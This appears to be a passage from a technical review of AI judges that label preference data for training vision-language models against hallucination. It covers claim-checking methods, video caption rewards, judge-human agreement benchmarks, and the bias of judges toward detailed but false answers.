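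A judge that is right about 85% of claims can still produce fairly reliable preference pairs. Suppose two answers make six different claims each, with one false claim in answer A and three in answer B, and the judge's mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions. Ranking the answers by how many claims the judge marks as false puts A above B in 78% of cases, gives a tie in 16% and puts B above A in 6%. RLAIF-V doesn't use ties, so about 93% of the remaining pairs would have the right label. If answer B has only two false claims, that share drops to 79%. Developers could get more reliable labels by keeping only pairs with a large difference in score, but they would have fewer pairs to train on.

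FGAIF (Jing and Du, 2024) uses fine-grained checks for training. As Yu and colleagues describe it, ChatGPT splits a response into parts and sorts them by whether they concern an object's existence, an attribute or a relation. LLaVA 1.5 13B then provides the feedback used to score the response. Sorting errors by type would let developers penalise an invented object more heavily than a wrong colour, for example, whereas RLAIF-V counts each as one rejected claim.

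In HSA-DPO (Xiao et al., 2024), GPT-4 and GPT-4V check 6,000 image descriptions for hallucinations, and a 40B model learns to detect hallucinations from their output. A 34B model then rewrites the hallucinated sentences, and the original and rewritten text form a preference pair.

Unlike counting rejected claims, rewriting can remove a mistake that all of a model's answers share, just as the human corrections in RLHF-V can. But if the detector flags a true detail, such as a dog being brown, the rewriter may replace it with a false one.

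Yu and colleagues criticise both methods for relying on commercial models and covering only errors about objects, attributes and relations in image captions. The reliance on a commercial model matters less for FGAIF, because ChatGPT only processes text and an open model checks the image. A developer could probably replace ChatGPT with an open text model, since RLAIF-V's method is fully open.

### Checking parts of a video caption

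A description of a video can get the order of events wrong even when each claim in it is true on its own. In *From Plausible to Grounded*, Quan, Shi and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to reward a video model for getting both the details and the order right. They use no separate judge. The model answers questions about each video, and the correct answers come from the video's reference caption.

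The team started by testing Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 examples that people had checked. The model got the relation between objects right in 36.6% of cases. In those cases, it got the object's attribute right only 59.7% of the time. When it got both right, it was correct about whether the object existed only 78.3% of the time. A model that correctly reports that a man is holding a red cup should always report that there is a cup, so Qwen3-VL-8B probably guessed some of the relations.

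During training, a small text model splits the model's caption and the reference caption into objects, attributes and relations. The system also extracts events, and it numbers repeated items so that it can tell one cup from another. Three rewards then score the result:

- The scene-graph reward compares the objects, attributes and relations in the two captions.
- The temporal reward uses yes/no questions about the order and repetition of events, such as "Did the man pour the eggs into the pan before he beat them?"
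- The question-answering reward uses yes/no questions about objects, attributes, relations and who took part in an event.

For the temporal and question-answering rewards, the score is the share of questions that the model answers correctly from the video. For the scene-graph reward, the score for each type of item is

$$q = \frac{2m}{|U(y)| + |U(y^*)|},$$

where $|U(y)|$ is the number of items of that type in the model's caption, $|U(y^*)|$ is the number in the reference caption, and $m$ is the number of matches, with partial credit for similar items. Each item can match only one other.

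Suppose the reference caption for the omelette clip mentions a man, eggs, chopsticks and a pan, and the model's caption mentions a man, eggs, a fork and a pan. Leaving aside partial credit, three objects match, so the score is $6/8 = 0.75$. If the model also mentions a "skillet", the pan still counts as only one match and the score drops to $6/9$, or about 0.67, so the model can't earn extra reward by repeating itself. But the score drops by the same amount if the model instead adds the bowl, which is in the video but not in the reference caption. The scene-graph reward penalises true details that the reference omits, as does a caption-based judge that treats details missing from the caption as errors.

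The yes/no questions avoid this problem. The system creates a question with the answer "no" only when the model's caption conflicts with the reference, for example by calling a black pan silver. It doesn't create one just because the caption includes a detail missing from the reference.

However, the model can answer these questions correctly even when its caption is wrong. Suppose the reference caption yields five questions and the model answers four correctly, for a score of 80%. If its caption wrongly calls the pan silver, the system adds the question "Is the pan silver?" If the model correctly answers no, its score rises to five out of six, or 83%, even though its caption has one more error. The scene-graph reward works against this, but its weight is 0.15, compared with 0.35 for question answering and 0.25 for the temporal reward.

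The team trained on only 1,891 captions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows results on two video hallucination tests, including EventHallusion, which focuses on events.

| Model | VideoHallucer before | VideoHallucer after | EventHallusion before | EventHallusion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51.4 | 55.8 | 68.4 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7 | 56.8 | 66.8 | 73.4 |
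| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.0 | 62.5 | 77.0 | 78.0 |

Leaving out the question-answering reward lowered the 8B model's average on these tests by about two points, and leaving out either of the other rewards lowered it by a little over one. On two other base models, rival methods did better. With LLaVA-OneVision, for instance, this method averaged 56.4, while Season, which changes how the model generates text instead of training it, averaged 59.3.

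The improvement also depends heavily on the number of video frames. The results in the table use eight. With 32 frames, the 8B model scored 60.3 on VideoHallucer and 72.9 on EventHallusion without this training, so extra frames alone helped about as much as the training did on EventHallusion and more on VideoHallucer. With 64 frames, the trained model scored less than one point higher than the untrained one on each test.

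When the team repeated its test after training, accuracy rose to 47.8% on relations, 78.4% on attributes and 92.1% on existence. But on a separate benchmark, where GPT-4o-mini graded the 8B model's captions, accuracy rose only from 44.0% to 44.8%. The training may therefore have improved the model's answers to questions about a video without making its captions much more accurate.

### Where claim checking can fail

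Mistakes can begin when the language model extracts claims. If it leaves out the sentence about the bicycle, the judge never checks that sentence, and answer A's score rises from −1 to 0. Leaving out the brown dog wouldn't change the score, because true claims don't count. Quan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assess their parser on 48 sentences, and it rated about 87% of the results usable for checking objects and attributes.

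Leaving out opinions can also let unsupported claims go unchecked. Nothing in the photograph supports "The woman seems to be waiting for her husband," but the extractor may skip it as an interpretation. A model could then learn to phrase made-up details as guesses.

The number of claims also depends on how finely the extractor splits the text. "A red bicycle is leaning against the bench" could become one claim or three: there is a bicycle, it is red, and it is leaning against the bench. With three claims, a single invented object counts as much as three unrelated errors. Jing and colleagues had annotators remove redundant facts for their human evaluation, but an automatic pipeline has no annotators to do this.

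A claim can lose its context when it becomes a separate sentence. If an answer correctly says "In the poster behind her, a man is riding a horse", the extractor might write only "A man is riding a horse". The judge may then reject the claim because the scene has no real horse. If the photograph has two dogs and the answer says "The one on the left is asleep", the claim "The dog is asleep" doesn't identify which dog. RLAIF-V's instruction to write self-contained sentences should prevent some of these errors, but it relies on the language model to include the context each claim needs.

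Negative claims can cause errors in the next step, when a language model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. "There is no bicycle" becomes "Is there no bicycle?", because the instructions require the model to keep the negation. A "no" from the judge could mean that there is no bicycle, but the system would reject the claim.

Some judges also tend to answer yes, as several early models did on POPE. If this bias affects all claims equally, it mostly reduces the amount of usable data. Suppose a judge accepts every true claim but also half of the false ones. When it compares an answer containing one false claim with an answer containing three, it ranks them correctly in 69% of cases, ties them in 25% and reverses them in 6%. After ties are discarded, about 92% of the remaining pairs have the right label.

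The bias does more harm if it depends on the content of the claim. A judge may accept a claim that there is a keyboard next to a laptop when there isn't one, because the two often appear together, but reject a claim about a goldfish bowl that is there. Training on its labels would then lead the model to invent typical objects and leave out unusual ones. Comparing the judge's answers with human labels separately for common and rare objects would reveal this, but measuring overall accuracy would not.

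Some errors don't belong to any single claim. For example, a photograph might show one brown dog lying on the ground near a bench, while the answer is "A brown dog is lying on the ground. Another dog is resting near the bench." The extractor might produce "There is a brown dog on the ground" and "There is a dog near the bench". The judge accepts both claims because each is true of the one dog, although the answer describes two. Similarly, "He pours the eggs into the pan and then beats them" can become two claims that are both true even if he beat the eggs first. The numbered objects and questions about order in Quan and colleagues' method can catch such errors if the reference caption describes the objects and events involved. In RLAIF-V, the judge can catch them only if the extractor writes the number of dogs or the order of events as a separate claim.

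## How often judges agree with people

To test a judge, researchers have people label a set of responses, give the judge the same responses and compare the two sets of verdicts. The comparison usually takes one of three forms, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, applied to image judges and *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still uses:

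- Scores: people and the judge rate each response from 1 to 5, and researchers calculate the correlation between the two sets of ratings. A judge that always gives one point more than people do still has a perfect correlation of 1.
- Pairs: people and the judge each choose the better of two responses or, in some tests, declare a tie. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which they make the same choice.
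- Rankings: people and the judge each put several responses in order. The error is the number of edits needed to turn one order into the other, divided by the number of responses. If the judge swaps the last two of four responses, that takes two edits, so the error is 0.5.

Accuracy on pairs matters most for DPO, which trains on pairs.

### A favourable case

Sun and colleagues reported one of the highest agreement figures in this literature. GPT-4 judged, without access to the images, whether responses from LLaVA and IDEFICS to MMHal-Bench questions contained a hallucination, and it agreed with people in 94% of cases. If the check covered both models' answers to all 96 questions, GPT-4 and people disagreed on about 12 of 192 responses.

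GPT-4's 94% agreement with people also depends on how common hallucinations were in the sample. If people found a hallucination in 70% of the responses, a judge that marked every response as hallucinated would agree with them 70% of the time. GPT-4 did much better than that, but its score should be compared with a baseline of this kind rather than with zero.

GPT-4 also had a list of the objects in the image and an answer written by a person, which meant it mostly had to compare two texts. Developers rarely have such an answer for each of the thousands of questions in their preference data, so they can't expect the same agreement when they label training pairs.

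Even a good reference answer doesn't let a judge check every claim. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where a photograph was taken. The reference answer is an airport in Houston, based on a "Welcome to Houston, Texas" slogan. LLaVA-RLHF's answer is the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport. A judge can use the reference to confirm the city, but not the baggage claim area or which of Houston's airports it is.

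### Why agreement figures vary

#### Ties

A judge's measured accuracy depends on how researchers count ties. Suppose people label 100 pairs, choosing a winner in 80 and calling the other 20 ties. A judge that never declares a tie picks the same winner in 64 of the 80. Its accuracy is 64% if ties count as errors, 80% if researchers drop them, and 84% if ties count as agreement, as they do in RLAIF-V.

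In MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4V's accuracy was 63.6% with ties included and 77.3% without them. Excluding ties can also change which judge scores higher. LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 46.0% to Gemini's 50.9% with ties, but 64.8% to Gemini's 61.5% without them.

The agreement rate without ties is probably more informative for preference training, because training on either ranking of two responses does little harm if people consider them equally good.

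#### Easy and hard pairs

A judge can easily tell a careful description from one full of invented objects, but two similar answers from the same model are harder to separate. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, measured this difference with pairs in which only one response reached the right answer. When two different models had written the responses, with short reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 87.2% of the time. When one model had written both, its accuracy fell to 73.6%. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, fell from 80.8% to 57.7%.

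The lower figures are the relevant ones for methods such as RLAIF-V and LLaVA-Hound, which sample both responses from the model they are training. A judge may look more reliable on a benchmark that mixes responses from many models than it would be in these methods.

#### A hallucination verdict or an overall preference

Detecting a hallucination is a narrower task than choosing the better of two responses. People may prefer a response because it is clearer or answers more of the question, even if it contains a small error. A judge can therefore be good at detecting hallucinations but disagree with people about overall quality, or the reverse.

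MM-RLHF, a paper by Zhang and colleagues, reports that GPT-4o's accuracy was 67.6% on hallucination and 49.1% on general questions. Qwen2-VL-72B was less accurate on hallucination (32.8%) than on general questions (38.1%). These results appear to come from VL-RewardBench, a 2025 test of image judges. A single overall score would hide such differences, so developers who want to reduce hallucination need a separate score for it.

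#### Labelling before or after the judge

Agreement also depends on whether people see the judge's verdict before they give their own. In MLLM-as-a-Judge, people first labelled the pairs independently. Annotators later reviewed the judges' verdicts and said whether they agreed. On the same ten datasets, GPT-4V matched the independent labels, including ties, in 68.3% of pairs, but the reviewers accepted its verdict in 79.3%.

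Reviewers may accept a reasonable verdict that they wouldn't have reached themselves, especially when the two responses are close. The accompanying explanation may also persuade them. This tendency to accept a given verdict could also have raised the 96.7% agreement in RLAIF-V, where people checked preferences that the method had already assigned.

### Benchmarks for image judges

#### MLLM-as-a-Judge

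Chen and colleagues collected 4,414 image instructions from 14 datasets, which include photographs, charts, maths problems and web pages. Six models wrote about 17,000 responses to them. Six of the paper's authors labelled the responses independently, with instructions to ignore each response's length, its position and the name of the model that wrote it.

GPT-4V was the best judge in 2024. It had an accuracy of 77.3% on pairs without ties, a correlation of 0.49 with human scores, and an average ranking error of 0.36. Its accuracy on pairs ranged from 64.7% for science questions to 92.2% for AI-generated images, and was 80.4% for COCO photographs. Gemini's correlation with human scores was only 0.30, partly because it gave most responses about 4 points.

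These results don't measure how well a judge detects hallucinations in the responses. The annotators looked for hallucinations in the judges' explanations instead, and the team collected examples in a separate "Hard" set. Having the judge reason in three extra steps reduced these hallucinations by roughly a third in pair comparisons, but GPT-4V's agreement with people on pairs without ties fell from 80.6% to 72.8% on ten of the datasets. So a judge can describe the image more accurately and still choose the response that people like less.

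High agreement doesn't prove that a judge used the image either, since GPT-4V scored 86.8% on a sample of pairs without receiving any images.

#### M-JudgeBench

M-JudgeBench, the benchmark from Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper, has 3,712 pairs based on existing test questions with known answers. Its labels come from those answers instead of human preferences, so a judge's score shows how often it picks the correct response, not how often it agrees with people. The pairs fall into three groups:

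- In 1,364 pairs, the responses have similar lengths and only one reaches the right answer.
- In 1,610 pairs, the lengths differ greatly and only one response reaches the right answer.
- In 738 pairs, both responses reach the right answer, but the team had a model insert an error into the reasoning of one.

The last group is closest to a hallucination test because about 250 of its inserted errors misdescribe something in the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 99.2% of these errors and GPT-4o detected 90.3%. R1-Reward, an open model trained as a judge, detected 79.8%.

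These scores probably overstate how well the judges would detect natural hallucinations. The questions were easy enough for several models to answer correctly, and each faulty response is a clean one with a single mistake added. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Gemini 3 Pro was also far better at locating inserted errors than natural ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, but it was only 64.8%, mainly because of 960 pairs in which one response gives the correct answer without explanation and the other gives a wrong answer with a detailed explanation. Gemini chose the correct answer in 23.3% of these pairs, and GPT-4o in 4.4%. Without them, Gemini's score would rise from 64.8% to about 79%, and GPT-4o's from 49.6% to about 65%. The overall score therefore depends heavily on how many such pairs the benchmark includes.

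#### M-Judger and two older benchmarks

The same team trained a series of judges called M-Judger, using a method meant to stop them from relying on response length. A model explores many lines of reasoning for each question, branching at each step. The team keeps short and long examples of both correct and incorrect reasoning, then pairs each correct example with an incorrect one. The correct response is longer in some pairs and shorter in others, so always choosing the longer one doesn't work.

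The team tested M-Judger on VL-RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench (another 2025 test of image judges) and M-JudgeBench. VL-RewardBench includes questions from RLAIF-V's data, so they removed overlapping questions before training. The team also left out the safety questions in Multimodal RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | M-JudgeBench |
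|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9 | 65.7 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after SFT on existing pairs | 77.2 | 65.4 | 53.5 |
| M-Judger 8B | 80.8 | 65.5 | 62.4 |
| UnifiedReward 7B after SFT on existing pairs | 81.6 | 63.5 | 51.2 |
| R1-Reward 7B | 71.9 | 80.1 | 44.5 |

In Chen and colleagues' own results, another model outscores M-Judger on each of the three benchmarks, although they claim that M-Judger performs best on all of them. R1-Reward leads it by almost 15 points on Multimodal RewardBench, UnifiedReward leads it slightly on VL-RewardBench, and even on M-JudgeBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads it by 2.3 points.

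The judges also rank very differently across benchmarks, with R1-Reward first on one and last on another. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on existing preference pairs improved its VL-RewardBench score by 13 points but left its Multimodal RewardBench score almost unchanged. Some of that training data came from RLAIF-V, so it may have resembled VL-RewardBench's questions even with the overlap removed. A developer choosing a judge should therefore test it on responses from the model it will score.

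In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 72.5%, on the hallucination questions that appear to come from VL-RewardBench. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 20.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses. It must have preferred the false response in most pairs, unless many of its verdicts were unusable.

All the judges in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, or, like M-Judger, are built on models that do. Newer models are considerably stronger, so the best current judges would probably agree with people more often, but these figures don't show by how much.

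### Benchmarks for video judges

Early tests of video judges were very small. MM-RLHF's benchmark has 25 video pairs with human rankings. GPT-4o ranked 20 of them correctly (80%), so its true accuracy could plausibly be from 61% to 91%.

*VideoRewardBench* (2025) has about 1,560 pairs of responses covering perception, knowledge, reasoning and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response in about 62% of the perception pairs, the category closest to hallucination. Its accuracy across all pairs was 63.6%, compared with 57.0% for GPT-4o.

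*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced VURB, a benchmark with 2,100 response pairs about 440 videos. Each response contains long reasoning, averaging 1,143 tokens compared with 104 in VideoRewardBench. As in M-JudgeBench, the labels depend on whether the final answer is correct. Three annotators reviewed the responses and removed those whose reasoning didn't support the answer, which reduced the set from 2,450 pairs to 2,100.

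This check doesn't guarantee that the preferred response is free of hallucination. A model could correctly answer that a man cooks an omelette but wrongly mention a cat on the counter in its reasoning. The response can still be labeled as preferred if the rest of the reasoning supports the answer.

#### Counting repeated votes

Judges that compare two responses sometimes favour whichever comes first or second. To reduce this effect, Wei and colleagues ask the judge eight times about each pair, changing the order at random. The judge gets credit only if it chooses the correct response more often than the wrong one.

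GPT-5.2's accuracy was 52.8% with two votes and 62.9% with eight. Part of this increase comes from the scoring rule, which counts ties as errors, because ties are more common with two votes. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25% with two votes and about 36% with eight. Flex-Judge's 37.3% is therefore about what guessing would achieve under this rule, although the paper compares the results with a random baseline of 50%, which makes that score look much worse than guessing.

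VideoDRM, a reward model trained by the team, has the highest score, 63.8%. It scores each response separately, so its votes never split and guessing would give it 50%. Its 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.2 may therefore come from the scoring method.

#### Long videos and the order of events

The table shows percentage accuracy on VURB's three types of question. The long-video questions come from videos lasting from tens of minutes to an hour.

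| Judge | General | Reasoning | Long videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.6 | 63.1 | 63.0 |
| Seed1.6-VL-Thinking | 61.6 | 60.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.3 | 51.0 | 57.1 |
| VideoDRM, trained on video pairs only | 67.5 | 63.4 | 51.7 |
| VideoDRM, trained on video and image pairs | 65.6 | 62.8 | 62.2 |

Accuracy generally didn't fall on long videos, and two judges did better on them. But the questions also changed, so this doesn't show that length makes no difference. VideoDRM receives at most 180 frames, which are 20 seconds apart in a one-hour video. If the long-video questions mostly concern things that stay visible for minutes, these frames may be enough to answer them. A fair test would ask the same questions about short and long versions of the same video.

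VideoDRM's results suggest that a judge's accuracy depends on its training data. When trained only on video pairs, its accuracy on long videos was close to guessing, although it did better than the other judges on general questions. Adding 210,000 image pairs raised its long-video accuracy by more than 10 points.

Neither VURB nor VideoRewardBench has a separate category for the order of events. VURB includes questions from tests of motion and change over time but counts them as general questions, so its results don't show whether judges are worse at noticing when a response puts two events in the wrong order. The VLM-RLAIF results suggest that judges may be, at least when they rely on frames alone.

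A judge with modest accuracy can still be useful. Wei and colleagues had VideoDRM choose the best of eight answers to each question in Video-Holmes, a video reasoning test. This raised accuracy from 44.7% to 63.5%, excluding questions where all eight answers were right or all were wrong. But VideoDRM was trained partly on Video-Holmes training questions, so it might help less with unfamiliar ones.

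### How often people agree with each other

Human labels contain mistakes and differences of opinion, so even a perfect judge wouldn't agree with them every time. Suppose two annotators choose between the same two responses, and each independently makes the right choice with probability $a$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

If the two annotators agree on 80% of pairs, then $a$, the probability that each chooses correctly, is about 0.89. A judge that always chose correctly would therefore agree with either annotator only about 89% of the time.

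The same reasoning applies to GPT-4V's 77.3% agreement with human labels in MLLM-as-a-Judge. If the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time, GPT-4V would have made the right choice in about 85% of pairs. If they agreed 70% of the time, it would have been right in about 93%. These estimates assume that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. If both tend to choose the longer response, for example, they can agree often and still be wrong.

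Agreement between people may be low when they assess hallucination, as it was for the AI-generated designs in *TASTE*. Benchmarks with answer-based labels, such as M-JudgeBench and VURB, avoid this problem only because they don't test human preferences.

*Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (Shih, Wu and Chen, 2026) compared Gemini 3 Pro as a judge with three individual annotators. Each rated three models' answers about 50 images and 50 AI-generated videos from 0 to 5. The judge received a reference answer along with the image or video. The table shows average scores.

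| Answers by | Three people, images | Judge, images | Three people, videos | Judge, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.46, 3.82, 3.98 | 3.94 | 3.70, 4.10, 4.20 | 4.54 |
| Phi-4 | 2.20, 2.66, 1.80 | 2.24 | 2.78, 3.60, 3.50 | 3.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 2.52, 3.28, 2.28 | 2.32 | 2.82, 3.50, 3.02 | 3.06 |

The annotators' averages differed by up to a point, and the annotators disagreed about whether Phi-4 or Qwen 2.5 did better on videos. The judge's average fell within the range of theirs in five of the six cases. By this measure, replacing an annotator with the judge would usually change the results no more than replacing that annotator with another person.

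The exception was Gemini 2.5's video answers, which the judge scored higher than any of the annotators did. Shih and colleagues describe the judge as slightly stricter than people, but it scored Gemini 2.5 above the human average on images, videos, text and audio. The judge may have favoured a model from its own family, although the sample is too small to be sure.

A judge and a person can also disagree about individual answers even when their average scores are similar. If the person scores two answers 5 and 1 and the judge scores them 1 and 5, both averages are 3, but they would prefer different answers when labeling the preference pair.

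## Why judges reward detailed but false answers

A user shares a photograph of a park bench and asks for the name of the park. One answer says that the photograph doesn't show the name. Another gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on the bench. Human annotators preferred the first answer, but an AI judge with the same photograph chose the second. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) use this case in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* to illustrate informativeness bias, a judge's tendency to favour the more detailed answer even when the image contradicts it. When they asked the same model directly for the park's name, it correctly said that the photograph doesn't show it.

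### Judging without the image

A judge that checks answers against the image should do worse without it. Zou and colleagues measure this with an image reliance score:

$$\text{IRS} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(Q, I, y^c, y^r) = y^c]\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(Q, y^c, y^r) = y^c]\big].$$

Here $f$ is the judge's choice, $Q$ the question, $I$ the image, $y^c$ the answer that people preferred and $y^r$ the other answer. The first term is the judge's accuracy with the image, and the second is its accuracy without the image. The table shows both as percentages.

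| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45 | 65.46 | 61.12 | 57.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92 | 64.94 | 56.25 | 53.71 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.28 | 62.46 | 59.46 | 55.44 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95 | 59.96 | 48.83 | 46.31 |

Without the image, GPT-4o scored one point lower on the first benchmark and about three points lower on the second, while LLaVA-1.6-34B scored slightly higher on the first.

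A low score doesn't prove that a judge ignored the image, because gains and losses cancel out. If the image corrected 10% of the verdicts and spoiled another 9%, the score would be one point. The image's effect also depends on the kind of verdict. In tests by Chen and colleagues, removing visual information barely affected GPT-4V's accuracy in comparing pairs of responses, but lowered the correlation between its scores for single responses and people's scores from 0.44 to 0.30.

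Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 mostly newer judges by tampering with the input. The judge first scores a response from 1 to 10. It then scores the same response again after the team has replaced the image with a black one, or with an unrelated picture. A reliable judge should lower its score, and the measure is the share of the possible drop that actually happens:

$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}\right],$$

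where $y$ is the original score and $\hat{y}$ the score after the change. The average leaves out responses that scored 1 to begin with. A response that falls from 9 to 5 has lost four of a possible eight points, which gives 0.5. As a comparison, the team also swapped the question for an unrelated one.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
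| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.99 |

All five judges detected when a response didn't fit the question, but GPT-5.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B often gave high scores to responses about a different picture. At GPT-5.1's average, a response that scored 9 with the right image would score about 6.6 with a random one. Newer models have replaced most of these judges, but the differences between models of similar age suggest that a generally capable model doesn't necessarily use the image well.

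Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was tested in both papers, gave much lower scores when the picture was wrong. Yet its accuracy at choosing between paired answers fell only two points when Zou and colleagues removed the picture. A judge can apparently detect that a response describes the wrong scene and still make little use of the right picture when choosing between two plausible answers.

### Measuring the preference for detail

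To find out what the judges relied on instead, Zou and colleagues first had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative. It received the question and both answers but no image, and was instructed to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. Human annotators chose the same answer as GPT-4o in 91 of 100 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 94 of 100 from VL-RewardBench.

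The team then split the pairs into two groups. In the informativeness-driven subset (IDS), people preferred the more informative answer. In the correctness-driven subset (CDS), they preferred the less informative one, which the team takes to mean that the other answer was wrong. Informativeness bias is the difference between the judge's accuracy on the two:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{IDS}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{CDS}}.$$

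A judge that does equally well on both groups has a bias of zero. A judge that always picks the more informative answer gets every pair right in the first group and none in the second, so its bias is 100 points.

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's bias was 59.0 points, its overall accuracy was 66.45%, and the second group made up 32% of the pairs. These three numbers determine its accuracy on each group:

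$$\text{Acc}_{\text{IDS}} = 66.45 + 0.32 \times 59.0 \approx 85.3,$$
$$\text{Acc}_{\text{CDS}} = 66.45 - 0.68 \times 59.0 \approx 26.3.$$

These derived figures match the paper's reported results. GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when humans preferred the more detailed answer, but only 26% of the time when they preferred the less detailed one, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less biased, at 40.6 points, but was still right on only 39.3% of the pairs where humans preferred the less detailed answer.

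This also explains why removing the image made so little difference. A rule that always chose the more informative answer would score 68% on this benchmark, slightly more than GPT-4o did with the image. If the two groups were equally large, the rule would score 50% and GPT-4o about 56%.

The judges did use the image somewhat. Removing it lowered their accuracy more on the conflicting pairs than on the others and increased their informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points.

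Some of the measured bias may come from the method. GPT-4o both labeled which answers were more informative and served as a judge, so its own preferences could inflate its measured bias, although LLaVA-1.6-34B had a similar bias of 60.2 points. People may also have preferred some of the shorter answers for being to the point, even though the longer ones were true.

Errors in the human labels would also add to the bias. Suppose people really prefer the more informative answer in 70% of pairs, but one label in ten is wrong at random. Many of the pairs where the less informative answer is labelled as better would then be mislabelled, and even a perfect judge would have a bias of 16 points. Zou and colleagues found many errors in both benchmarks and corrected them by hand before running their tests. The remaining errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 59 points.

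The judging instructions probably contribute too, because they list depth and level of detail alongside accuracy without giving accuracy priority. A developer could try changing the instructions before trying a more elaborate remedy, but the paper doesn't test this.

### What these labels teach a model

If GPT-4o labelled 100 preference pairs with the same mix as MLLM-as-a-Judge, its choices would look roughly like this:

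| | GPT-4o chooses the more detailed answer | GPT-4o chooses the less detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the more detailed answer (68 pairs) | 58 | 10 |
| People prefer the less detailed answer (32 pairs) | 24 | 8 |

GPT-4o would get 34 labels wrong, 24 of them by choosing the more detailed answer. In total, it would choose the more detailed answer in 82 pairs, compared with 68 for people.

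Training with DPO on the judge's label for the park pair would make the invented name more likely relative to the honest answer. Across thousands of pairs labeled this way, preferred answers would differ from rejected ones most consistently in how much detail they contain, so the model could learn to add detail whether or not the image supports it. LLaVA-RLHF's early reward model had a similar effect by encouraging longer responses.

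The result could be worse for a model that hallucinates often, because every extra detail is another chance for an error. If the more detailed answer were the worse one in half of the pairs, and GPT-4o's accuracy on each kind of pair stayed the same, GPT-4o would mislabel 44 of every 100 pairs. In 37 of those 44, it would wrongly choose the more detailed answer.

Claim checking, as in RLAIF-V, should be less vulnerable because the judge never compares whole answers. But Zou and colleagues tested only judges that compare whole answers, so their results don't show how much claim checking would help.

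### How much of the bias is about length

More informative answers are usually longer, so judges might simply prefer longer answers. Zou and colleagues measured this length bias the same way as informativeness bias, by taking a judge's accuracy when people preferred the longer answer and subtracting its accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, length bias was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, well below each model's informativeness bias.

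The team then made the two answers in each pair nearly equal in length. They told GPT-4o to pad the shorter one by repeating or rewording its content without adding information, and kept only pairs that differed in length by at most five words. This lowered GPT-4o's informativeness bias from 59.0 to 44.6 points, Llama 3.2's from 52.9 to 40.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7.

The padding may cause part of the remaining bias. The less informative answer is usually shorter, so padding usually makes that answer repetitive, and a judge may mark it down for that. This would raise accuracy on the first group and lower it on the second, which increases the measured bias. Cutting the longer answer down to its main claims would be a useful second test.

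Other studies disagree about how much length alone matters. *MLLM-Bench* (2023) found that GPT-4V's preferences hardly changed with the difference in length between two answers. That benchmark gives the judge specific criteria for each question, which may reduce the effect of length. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4V and Gemini tended to prefer longer answers. *Flex-Judge* (2025), a paper on judges trained only on text, reports that its own models' length preferences are closer to those of people.

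### Failing to see and failing to use what it sees

A judge may prefer a false answer because it misreads the image, or because it reads the image correctly but doesn't use that reading in its judgment. Zou and colleagues give several examples of the second error. In one, Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model, preferred a description of a cat on a silver laptop. When asked to describe the picture, it correctly wrote that the laptop was black. The team says that judges often make this second error, but gives only examples and no rate.

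In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often each kind of failure occurs. They made a second version of each correct response, changing visual details such as the colour or number of objects but keeping the style and line of reasoning. A judge makes an error if it fails to rank the correct version higher. After each error, the team asked the judge the original question about the image. A wrong answer counts as a failure to see, and a right one as a failure to use what the judge saw.

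| Judge | Correct | Failed to see | Saw but didn't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

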